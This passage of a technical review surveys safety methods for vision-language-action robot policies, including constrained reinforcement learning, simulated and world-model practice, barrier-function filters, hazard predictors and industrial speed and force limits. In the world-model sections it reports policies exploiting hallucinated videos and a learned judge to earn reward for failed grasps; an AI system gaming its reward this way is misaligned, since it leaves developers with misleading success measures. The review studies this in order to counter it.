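| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Most of the improvement came from corners and blind spots, which were by far the most common violations. Zhang and colleagues' claim that violations fell substantially in every category holds against SPOC but not against FLaRe, since SafeVLA disturbed dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe did. If they ran the usual 200 trials, this means 13 violations against 4, and a single bad trial could account for the difference. Still, a limit on total violations puts little pressure on the policy to avoid a rare hazard, even if it is the most dangerous one, so a separate limit for each hazard would help.

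Training penalises only the hazards that someone has listed. To test whether SafeVLA had learned caution more generally, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate five new categories of unsafe behaviour, including falling objects, collisions with walls and misuse of electrical appliances. SafeVLA's total cost for these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original five rules already covered between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category, so this barely tested SafeVLA's response to unfamiliar hazards. Heat, spilled liquid and people walking past would be better tests.

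The limit also applies only to conditions like those in training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials together, the cost on the object-finding task rose to 3.2, above the 2.32 limit. That was still about a quarter of FLaRe's cost under normal conditions.

### Limiting the worst moment instead

One remedy is to limit the average number of violations in the worst few per cent of trials, a measure called conditional value at risk. Zhang and colleagues list this as future work. It would catch the one trial in 100 with 200 violations, but it wouldn't identify which situations are dangerous. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is fundamentally unsuited to keeping a policy safe in every state, because it gives violations the same weight in all of them.

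*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) scores a path by its lowest safety margin instead of the sum of its violations. The margin at each moment is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is violating a rule. Suppose the margin is the arm's distance from the kettle minus 5 centimetres. If the next four margins are 10, 4, −1 and 6 centimetres, the path has a value of −1 and counts as unsafe, although its average margin is almost 5. A critic learns to estimate the lowest margin ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from then on.

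If the critic's estimate for a situation is above a threshold, training uses only the reward. If it is below, training ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards actions with a better worst margin. The policy therefore can't learn to accept a collision for a faster delivery, as long as the critic detects the danger.

Tayal and Nambi also used a stricter measure of success, which counts a trial only if the robot completes the task without a single violation:

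| Policy | Find an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45%, cost 13.2 | 15%, cost 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59%, cost 1.82 | 34%, cost 8.98 |
| ShieldVLA | 68%, cost 1.44 | 49%, cost 5.50 |

SafeVLA's scores are much lower here than the 86.5% and 63.7% in its own tests. The trials may not match exactly, but the gap suggests that about a third of its successes at finding objects, and nearly half of those on the combined task, included at least one violation.

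ShieldVLA did better, partly, it seems, because of how it uses the critic. On a separate navigation task, when Tayal and Nambi used the same critic for an ordinary Lagrangian penalty instead, violation-free success fell from 54% to 33% and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

However, the critic depends on accurate margins. A vision-language model estimates these by answering questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi then adjust its answers using a single safe-or-unsafe label per trial. Very rare accidents remain a problem because the critic needs enough examples of situations close to them. ShieldVLA still failed to complete about half of the find-and-pick-up trials safely, and all its tests were in simulation.

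### Constrained RL on physical robots

In the latest version of *SafeVLA*, Zhang and colleagues test a policy on a pair of physical robot arms with robotic hands. They report that it avoided obstacles in a picking-up task, as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or collision count and still name reliance on simulation as a main limitation. The physical set-up also used separate software to work out object positions from the camera images, which made the task easier.

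*SafeDojo* (2026) used a Lagrangian method to improve a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The policy practised inside a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. It made 16 attempts from each starting point, and training favoured those with better progress and a lower predicted risk of contact than the rest. The limit on risk applied to the 16 riskiest steps of each attempt, so a long safe stretch couldn't offset a short dangerous one.

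They then tested several policies on real Franka arms, with a box in the way. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, with ten trials of each.

| Training | Successes out of 50 | Successes without touching the box | Successes that touched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| PPO, reward for success only | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| WoVR, practice in a world model, success only | 33 | 11 | 22 |
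| SafeVLA's method | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 3 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that success and safety need separate scores. WoVR more than tripled the number of successes, but two-thirds of them involved hitting the box. SafeVLA's method and SafeDojo both used a safety cost, and with each, about nine in ten successes avoided hitting the box. SafeDojo also had the most successes overall, so its robot wasn't avoiding the box by doing less.

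Fifty trials per method is a small test, and the differences between the methods were much smaller in simulation. With obstacles near the target, SafeDojo completed 53% of trials without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method. With obstacles in places that weren't in the training data, the two were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. The physical results also leave out collisions in failed trials and count a light touch the same as a hard blow.

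The penalty for a violation, which is set by a multiplier, was harder to tune than it should be in theory. On one simulated task, starting the multiplier at 0.2 gave 58% safe success, compared with 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. The multiplier is supposed to recover from a bad starting value as it adjusts during training, but training lasted at most 100 updates, which left little time for this.

Both SPOC and this version of OpenVLA-OFT choose from a fixed set of actions, so these results may not carry over to policies that generate movements by flow matching. Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5 with a different method, direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between better and worse examples. Using their benchmark's safety labels, they reduced the share of simulated trials with a safety violation from 15.0% to 9.2%.

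## Can simulated trials replace physical ones?

A robot that learns from its own trials discovers which actions are dangerous by taking them. If training needs 20 examples of a spilled kettle, the robot has to spill boiling water 20 times. A supervisor who always stops the arm in time prevents the spills, but then the recordings contain no examples of them.

Trying out uncertain actions, which researchers call exploration, can cause collisions, wear and damage on a physical robot, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *WISE* (2026). Roboticists have long used simulation partly for this reason. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), an essay by a Google roboticist, lists fewer safety worries during learning among simulation's well-known advantages.

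Robots can practice in two kinds of simulation. A physics simulator uses equations and properties such as mass and friction to calculate how objects move. A world model, like the one SafeDojo used, learns from recordings to predict camera images.

| Where the robot practises | What a mistake costs | What can be wrong | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | Damage, injury, time to reset the scene | The practice room may differ from the home | Hundreds for one robot, thousands for a fleet |
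| Physics simulator | Computing time | Friction, soft materials, liquids, appearance | Tens of thousands or more |
| World model | More computing time | Any part of the prediction, especially late in a long trial | Tens of thousands |

### Practice in a physics simulator

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which means further imitation learning on a pretrained policy. Both trained policies started from OpenVLA and had to make a simulated arm put an object on a plate.

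The supervised version was trained to imitate 16,000 demonstrations produced by motion-planning software, and adding more didn't help. The RL version started by imitating only 140 demonstrations and was then trained further with PPO. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training took about 42 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

| Test | Supervised | RL |
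|---|---|---|
| Conditions like those in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Arm starts in an unusual position | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moves during the trial | 28.6% | 74.5% |

RL helped most when the arm got into situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered. When the simulator moved the object partway through a trial, the supervised policy tended to carry on regardless, while the RL policy had learned to correct itself. It had also learned to retry failed grasps. But RL didn't make the policy much less sensitive to changes in appearance. On an unfamiliar table, each version lost about a tenth of its usual success rate.

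The comparison probably favors RL somewhat. Motion-planning software takes similar paths every time, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation handles errors better when demonstrations are more spread out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations might have been more varied. They also tested only one kind of task and measured success, not collisions.

Training in a simulator doesn't necessarily teach a policy to follow instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a version of π0.5 trained with PPO on LIBERO's usual instructions and scenes. On tests that swapped targets or tasks, its success rate stayed within four percentage points of what it had been before that training.

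### From the simulator to a real arm

A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines this sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between two functions:

next state in the simulator = *f*(sim)(*x*, *u*, *e*)

next state in reality = *f*(real)(*x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the command and *e* is the simulator's settings, such as an object's mass. If the simulated counter is too slippery, a push that slides the kettle in the simulator may tip it over in the real kitchen.

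The gap between simulation and reality is small for some skills. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the skill to a physical robot without changes. Walking is relatively easy to simulate because the floor doesn't move. Hammering a nail is harder because the result depends on the forces between the hand and the hammer. Lee argues that nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine well enough to train a robot to handle it.

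One remedy is to keep some real data in the training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and used them to generate 1,000 simulated ones. The policy first imitated both sets and then practised in the simulator with this loss:

total loss = RL loss + *β* × imitation error on the real demonstrations

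The second term penalises the policy for forgetting how to act on real camera images, and *β* sets the size of that penalty. The table shows average success on a real arm over four tasks.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, followed by RL in the simulator | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The simulator only roughly matched the real set-up, with different materials and lighting, but real data made up for much of the difference. When Shi and colleagues instead varied the simulated textures heavily and transferred the policy directly, it picked and placed successfully in 11% of trials, compared with 81% for the full method.

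The benefit of simulator practice varied a lot between tasks. With π0.5, it raised the success rate from 10% to 65% for opening a drawer, but only from 10% to 18% for pushing the cube named in the instruction. Each drawer figure comes from 20 trials, so it is rough.

### Practice inside a predicted video

Building a simulator for every kitchen would take a lot of work, and it still might not get the dishcloth right. A world model can learn such things from video. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, introduced Prophet, a world model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on a large collection of robot recordings and then on 800 recordings of their own arm doing four tasks. A policy practises in it like this:

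1. Prophet starts from a photograph of the real scene.
2. The policy outputs an action chunk, and Prophet generates a short video of what would happen.
3. The policy receives the last frame and outputs its next chunk. This repeats until the trial ends.
4. A vision-language model looks at 20 frames of the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. It does this five times, and the majority decides.
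5. Training compares eight such imagined trials and makes the actions from the better ones more likely.

For each task, the policy practised in up to 25,600 imagined trials, using only 20 photographs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues then tested it on the real arm in 60 trials per task.

| Policy | Before practice in Prophet | After |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| π0.5 | 52.1% | 82.1% |
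| OpenVLA-OFT | 35.4% | 62.9% |

These gains of 25 to 30 percentage points required no exploration on the physical robot. One task was pulling a tissue out of a box, which ordinary simulators handle badly because tissue is soft. π0.5's success rate on this task doubled from 33% to 67%.

Practice also changed how the robot picked up a bowl. In the demonstrations, people always picked it up from the left. The original policy very occasionally tried the right. After practice, it usually used the right, which was more reliable.

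A good physics simulator is still better where one exists. On LIBERO, practice in the simulator raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 79.9% to 90.1%, while practice in Prophet raised it to 84.5%. Prophet is so slow that its run was limited to 100 updates, while the simulator run was allowed up to 500. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also attribute the gap to prediction errors that build up over long trials and to mistakes by the model that judges the trials.

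### World models hallucinate too

A world model generates plausible video that may not obey physics. A robot arm might pass through a kettle, or a mug might slide into a gripper that missed it. If the video then shows the mug reaching the table as intended, the trial earns a reward, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat the missed grasp. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit such errors.

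Prophet shows how such a flaw can arise. People sometimes adjusted an object's position while recording demonstrations, and Prophet's videos sometimes contain similar adjustments. Zhang, Huang and colleagues present this as a sign that Prophet learned faithfully from its data. It is also a problem, because a tissue box in someone's home won't move into place by itself.

The most dangerous hallucination in a simulated trial would be a kettle that stays upright when a real one would tip over. Prophet can predict failures, such as a gripper that stops short of its target, even after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. But missed grasps are much more common in robot recordings than spills. A world model trained on few spills has little basis for predicting one, so researchers may still have to stage some with real kettles. Recordings of a few staged accidents could then inform thousands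 of simulated trials.

The model that judges the trials can also be wrong. To isolate this problem, Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a policy in LIBERO's physics simulator but took the reward from a learned judge. The true success rate rose from about 55% to 70% over roughly the first 300 updates and later fell, although the judge still labelled many trials as successes. By then it was labelling about 30% of failures as successes, up from 8%.

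Stopping after 200 updates avoided the decline, but researchers need the true success rate to know when to stop. Without an accurate simulator, they can measure it only through physical trials.

### Giving less weight to doubtful predictions

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to estimate how far each predicted clip can be trusted. They had the world model predict clips for recorded action sequences, then compared the predictions with the real recordings on image content, depth, motion and picture quality. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average of these four measures, so 0 means a very good prediction. The second network learned to estimate this score without seeing the true outcome, because an imagined trial doesn't have one.

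The estimate then reduces the reward:

adjusted reward = (1 − *α* × *H*) × reward

*H* is the hallucination score and *α* sets its weight. Suppose the policy tries three ways of reaching the mug. The first succeeds in a believable video, with *H* = 0.1. The second succeeds only because the arm passes through the kettle, with *H* = 0.8, and the third fails.

| Imagined trial | Reward | Adjusted, *α* = 0.3 | Adjusted, *α* = 1 |
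|---|---|---|---|
| Believable success | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Success through the kettle | 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Training makes an action more likely if its trial scores above the group's average. With *α* = 0.3, the impossible reach still scores above average, so training reinforces it, though less strongly. With *α* = 1, it scores below average, so training discourages it. The formula leaves a reward of 0 unchanged, so it can't correct the opposite error, in which the world model wrongly predicts that a good action will fail.

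The detector seems to work well. People marked 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated. Given a random hallucinated clip and a random one without hallucinations, the detector would score the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. A measure of picture quality alone would do so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp, attractive video is no evidence that the prediction is right.

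The hallucination score had a smaller effect on the policies. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. The same training without the score reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from practice in the world model. On one of the three groups, the score made the policy slightly worse at the shared setting of *α* = 0.3 but helped at *α* = 1.

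Most of this evidence comes from short benchmark tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran a small test in which a real G1 humanoid robot had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The robot succeeded in 32 of 40 trials after practice with their method, compared with 27 before practice and 29 with WoVR's method. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. WoVR was also at a disadvantage in all these comparisons, because Chen and colleagues left out the part that updates the world model as the policy changes.

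Other methods limit how much the policy depends on long predictions. *WoVR+* (2026) ignores everything in an imagined trial after the first detected success. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues start short predictions only at important moments, such as when the gripper is about to touch something. On three simulated tasks, their method used about 80% fewer starting points than predicting throughout and raised success from 60.4% to 68.3%.

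The method also predicts the result of each action twice and discards the comparison if the two predictions differ too much. This should catch random errors, but a world model that always predicts the kettle will stay upright would pass the check even when the real kettle would tip over.

### Where should robots do most of their practice?

Kyle Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to follow the path of language models. Those models first learned by imitation, which rewarded confident guesses. Developers then trained them with RL on problems such as mathematics and coding, and Vedder credits RL with removing most hallucinations. Robot policies are still at the imitation stage. Vedder thinks it is untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable, and is highly confident that the answer is RL in traditional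 simulators built from real scenes.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) similarly argues that failures on physical robots are slow to identify and costly to recover from. The company had just acquired SceniX, which turns real robots and rooms into simulations, so it has a commercial interest in simulated trials.

Lee's account helps explain a weakness in the comparison with language models. A program that passes its tests in training will usually run just as well elsewhere, and a computer can check a proof exactly, but a simulated kettle only approximates a real one. A scan of a kitchen gives the simulator the kettle's shape and position, but it may not show how full the kettle is or how slippery the counter is.

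Physical Intelligence and AgiBot have put more weight on physical trials, which get friction and fluid flow right automatically. They have the stronger evidence on difficult materials:

- **Contact:** Both sides have results. Simulator practice helped Shi and colleagues' robot open drawers, while physical practice taught Physical Intelligence's robots to drive screws and plug in cables, which need much more precision.
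- **Liquids:** Physical practice improved robots that make espresso and tea. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested liquids. Prophet can generate a realistic video of pouring, but none of its four real-robot tasks involved a liquid.
- **Cloth:** Physical practice produced robots that fold laundry quickly and reliably. The best evidence for simulated practice is the tissue task, and that used a world model, not the kind of simulator Vedder favours.

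In an introduction to *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Paxton (2026) writes that RL has not yet produced strong results in robot manipulation because the tasks are so hard to simulate. This seems right about simulators but too pessimistic about RL, given its results on laundry and espresso tasks.

Vedder's objection to physical practice is still reasonable, because even the fleets need people to judge trials and reset scenes, and they can't safely produce thousands of accidents. Simulators may also improve quickly. For now, it is probably best to do the most error-prone exploration in simulation and the final practice on real robots. Simulated practice has already replaced many physical trials, but the successful examples all depended on real recordings, and only physical tests showed that they had worked.

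### Keeping physical practice safe

Developers who train on real robots mainly rely on human supervisors to intervene, which can come too late. If a supervisor needs half a second to react and the arm moves at half a metre per second, the arm travels 25 centimetres before the supervisor can stop it, so the supervisor can't prevent it from hitting a kettle closer than that in its path.

Staying close to the original policy, as the RL token method and LWD do, also reduces the risk if that policy is already reasonably safe. Simulated practice can help by removing common mistakes before physical trials begin.

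Researchers can also make the accidents harmless. A kettle of cold water slides, tips and spills much like one of boiling water, so the trial still involves real physics, but a spill only wets the floor.

There is no such substitute for a toddler who runs into the kitchen. A robot can't practise collisions with people, and Lee considers human behaviour far harder to simulate than rope or wine. Protection against these collisions therefore can't depend on the policy having learned to avoid them by trial.

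## What can stop a bad action before the robot carries it out?

A component outside the policy can examine each movement the policy proposes before the motors carry it out, and change, replace or block it. This run-time check does not require retraining the policy. It can also protect people and objects that the policy never encountered in training, as long as the check has accurate information about them.

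### Slowing the arm near an obstacle

Many of these checks use a control barrier function. This is a formula *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a gripper near a kettle, *h* could be the distance between them minus a safety margin. The filter then requires that:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

The constant *α* sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from the kettle, the margin is 4 centimetres and *α* is 2 per second. Then *h* is 0.06 metres, and the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.30 metres per second straight at the kettle, the filter cuts this to 0.12.

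The speed limit falls as the gripper gets closer. It is 0.06 metres per second at 7 centimetres and zero at 4 centimetres. With a larger *α*, the arm brakes later and harder. If *α* were 10, the original command would pass unchanged until the gripper was 7 centimetres away.

The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one from the policy:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*(policy)‖² subject to the condition on *h*

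If the policy's command also moves the gripper sideways, past the kettle, the filter leaves that part alone.

### Adding a filter to a VLA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced AEGIS, which adds a barrier filter to an existing VLA:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction, and names the object most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in three dimensions.
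3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the object. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.
4. At every control step, the filter adjusts the policy's command to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

The filter takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, so it barely slows the robot. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested it on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles near the target or across the arm's path. Over 1,600 trials, the filter raised π0.5's share of collision-free trials from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

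Hu, Liu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and measured it correctly. Collisions still occurred in 31% of trials, and the researchers blame most of them on errors in perception. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit the kettle.

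### Protecting the rest of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The system also tracks the obstacle if it moves. In simulation, the robot disturbed the obstacle in 27.3% of trials, down from 65.6%, and task success stayed about the same. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

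Perception errors can't explain all the remaining collisions, because collisions still occurred in 14% of trials with stationary obstacles when the filter received the obstacles' exact shape and position. The filter only approximates how the forearm will move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. The moving obstacles travelled at only 5 centimetres per second, much more slowly than a toddler.

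Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their system doesn't pick out one obstacle. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and calculates *h* by solving Poisson's equation:

∇²*h* = *f*, with *h* = 0 on every obstacle's surface

Setting *f* to a negative number makes *h* positive in free space. For example, along a line between two obstacles a distance *L* apart, *f* = −2 gives *h* = *x*(*L* − *x*), where *x* is the distance from one obstacle. This is zero at both obstacles and highest halfway between them. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm. When the robot picks up a mug, the software adds points for the mug.

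Wilkinson and colleagues compared their method with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. They gave AEGIS the correct name of each obstacle, so it couldn't guard the wrong one.

| Filter | Trials without a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

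VLPSA had collisions in a third as many trials as AEGIS, but it didn't complete more tasks safely. Many of the trials it made safer ended in failure. In some of them, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

This problem affects barrier filters generally. A filter changes the next movement but doesn't plan another route, and it can push the arm into positions that the policy never saw in training. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of trials that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Adjusting a whole action chunk at once may help, since it keeps the commands consistent with each other. *LIBERO-Safety* describes a real robot that used this method to go round a fragile bottle and finish its task.

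### Predicting which movements will go wrong

A barrier function requires someone to write the hazard as a formula, whereas a learned predictor can use examples of movements that ended badly, such as a grasp after which the robot dropped a mug.

In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to judge a chunk of five commands before the robot runs it. The network receives the instruction, the camera images, the state of the arm and the proposed chunk. Its training labels came from about 1.28 million chunks in simulated trials. A critic estimated each chunk's advantage, with a penalty if a collision, drop or similar failure followed soon after. Chunks that scored below a threshold were labelled bad.

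When the network rejects a chunk, the policy draws new random noise and produces another, up to five chunks in total. On test data, the network wrongly passed 2.0% of bad chunks and wrongly rejected 4.9% of good ones. Because most chunks were good, 28% of its rejections were false alarms. Only about 5% of chunks were bad in the data that Sun and colleagues originally collected, and at that rate nearly half of rejections would be false alarms.

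A false alarm does little harm here, since the policy just tries again. Delay is a bigger problem. Each check takes 184 milliseconds, and the average time per decision rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. If a toddler reaches for the mug during that time, the robot may act on an image taken before the toddler moved.

Pre-VLA raised average success on LIBERO from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several candidates gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from using the network to choose. On six tasks that the original policy already did well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7%. These results come from simulation, and they don't show greater safety, because Sun and colleagues didn't count collisions and a chunk could count as bad just for making poor progress.

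### Going back to a safer position

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, measured hazards directly. Their network predicts the probability of a hazard and the time until it happens, for two kinds:

- **Body hazards:** the arm collides, gets stuck or moves out of control.
- **Object hazards:** the robot drops something, knocks it over or disturbs an object that isn't part of the task.

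About once a second, another small network uses these predictions to choose whether to let the policy continue, save the arm's current position as a safe waypoint, or return the arm to an earlier waypoint. After a return, the policy tries again with new random noise, so it may take a different path.

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop with π0 on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 trials of each:

| Method | Task success | Trials with a body hazard | Trials with an object hazard |
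|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New chunk from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Going back worked better than generating a new chunk on the spot, since an arm wedged against something may have no good next movement. On three real-robot tasks, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% on average without lowering success. Lou and colleagues needed labelled images from the real robots to adapt the predictor, but not the network that chooses actions.

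This is stronger evidence of safety than Pre-VLA's. However, Lou and colleagues don't report how often SafeLoop goes back unnecessarily. One decision per second is slow, since an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres between decisions. Going back also can't return spilled water to the kettle.

### What if no option is safe?

Sometimes a check detects danger but can't find a safe alternative. The systems handle this differently:

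| System | Speed | Normal response to danger | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's filter | About 2 milliseconds per command | Adjusts the command | Runs the policy's original command |
| Pre-VLA | 184 milliseconds per chunk | Asks for another chunk | Runs the rejected chunk with the best predicted advantage |
| SafeLoop | About one decision per second | Returns to a waypoint | Cancels the return |

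None of these fallbacks stops the arm, so the robot can keep moving in the situations that the check flagged as most dangerous. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a household robot needs a better last resort.

### Checking many plans

A planner could keep proposing plans until a checker approves one. However, every extra proposal gives the checker another chance to approve a bad plan. Soh and Lim analyse a planner that runs the first plan the checker accepts and does nothing if it rejects them all. Suppose the planner makes at most *q* proposals, and the checker accepts any given bad plan with a probability of at most *ε*. Then:

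*P*(running a bad plan) ≤ *q* × *ε*

If the checker wrongly passes 0.1% of bad plans, the probability that it passes at least one bad plan in 100 proposals is at most 10%. The actual probability may be much lower. It would be about 9.5% if all 100 plans were bad and the checker's errors were independent.

Making fewer proposals lowers this risk but more often leaves the robot without a plan to carry out. Suppose 1% of the planner's proposals are good and the checker accepts 95% of good plans. After 100 proposals, there is still a 38% chance that the checker hasn't accepted a good plan. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 314 proposals, which raises the upper bound on the chance of running a bad plan to about 31%.

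Long tasks make this much worse because small failure rates compound. If a task twice as long reduced the share of good plans to 0.01%, the planner would need more than 31,000 proposals. The formula would then give a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Soh and Lim conclude that the planner should use the checker's feedback to improve its next proposals. For example, the checker might report that the elbow would hit the kettle, and the planner could then rule out every plan that moves the elbow through that spot. If this doubled the share of good plans after each rejection, eight proposals would be enough in the first example, with a limit of 0.8%, and 15 would be enough for the longer task. They prove that the share has to grow by a constant factor like this, because slower, polynomial growth would still require exponentially many proposals as tasks get longer.

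Pre-VLA mostly filters, since each new candidate comes from the same policy in the same situation. It runs a rejected chunk when all five candidates fail the check, so the formula's limit doesn't apply to it. With a false-pass rate of 2.0%, that limit would again be 10%, this time for each decision.

The formula also requires the error rate to hold for every bad plan. A checker that can't recognise a hot kettle may pass nearly every plan that pushes one, even if its average error rate is 0.1%.

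### Limits on speed and force

Some protections don't need to predict what the policy will do. They limit how fast the arm moves and how hard it pushes, and they stop it when necessary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) updated its requirements for industrial robots in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers emergency, protective and normal stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. For robots that work near people, it also covers two further functions:

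- **Speed and separation monitoring** ties the robot's movement to its distance from people.
- **Power and force limiting** restricts how hard the robot can push if it touches somebody.

According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the force the standard permits depends on whether the robot traps part of a person's body or pushes a person who can move away. The standard sets pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges, and force limits, which matter for larger surfaces. The equipment maker IDEC says that robots also fall into two classes based on their mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and that the class determines the required level of safety.

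A speed limit makes every other check more effective because the robot can stop in a shorter distance. Suppose an arm takes 0.05 seconds to react to a stop signal and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels 2.5 centimetres before braking and 5 centimetres while braking. Halving the speed cuts the total stopping distance from 7.5 to 2.5 centimetres.

These functions can work with any policy, even an unsafe one, because they don't rely on the policy to choose safe actions. But a push too gentle to bruise anyone can still tip over a kettle of boiling water.

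The standard also wouldn't cover the kitchen robot, because ISO excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Makers of household robots can use the same functions, but this standard doesn't require them to. It also excludes dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid.

### What the checks can't detect

A filter depends on locating the obstacle correctly. Agarwal tested this by shifting the ellipsoid 5 centimetres away from a stationary obstacle, and the filter kept 73% of its benefit. When the obstacle moved 5 centimetres and the ellipsoid stayed in place, the filter kept only 28%. In six of 624 simulated trials, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object.

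A filter also has to let the robot touch some things, such as a mug it needs to pick up. VLPSA removes the target from its map of obstacles. If the software mistook the kettle for the target, the filter would no longer keep the arm away from the kettle.

A geometric filter checks only for collisions, so even with perfect perception it would let a robot hand a baby a knife if the arm hit nothing on the way.

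Other checks use a language model to judge meaning. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes RoboGuard, which turns safety rules written in ordinary language into formal logic. This reasoning is too slow to repeat for every command. A robot could combine the two methods by using a slow model to identify a kettle as hot and set a 15-centimetre margin, and a fast filter to enforce that margin. Brunke and colleagues have used barrier functions to enforce constraints based on meaning, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026).

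### When stopping is dangerous

When Lou and colleagues made a robot halt whenever their system predicted a hazard, it almost never completed a task. Leaving tasks unfinished would be reasonable if halting always prevented serious injuries, but it doesn't.

Stopping immediately can be unsafe, so the right response depends on what the robot is doing. An arm that halts abruptly while carrying a full kettle may spill it. An arm that stops while pressing somebody's hand against the counter keeps the hand trapped, and one that stops while holding a pan over a flame leaves the food heating. The robot may need to slow down gradually, put the kettle down or back away before it stops.

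Backing away has risks too. SafeLoop checks the return path for collisions, but a path that is safe for an empty gripper could still tip a full mug that the gripper is holding.

### Can filtered movements train the policy?

Each correction shows where the policy was about to go wrong, so it could be useful training data. Hu, Liu and colleagues recommend adding data from the unfamiliar positions that their filter pushes the robot into. Agarwal suggests giving the policy the corrected movements as feedback. Neither tested whether this works.

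A policy that simply imitates the corrected commands could learn the wrong behaviour. If the original policy commands 0.30 metres per second towards the kettle and the filter cuts this to 0.12, a policy that copies the correction will creep towards the kettle and get stuck in front of it. It would be better to imitate filtered trials in which the robot got round the kettle and delivered the mug.

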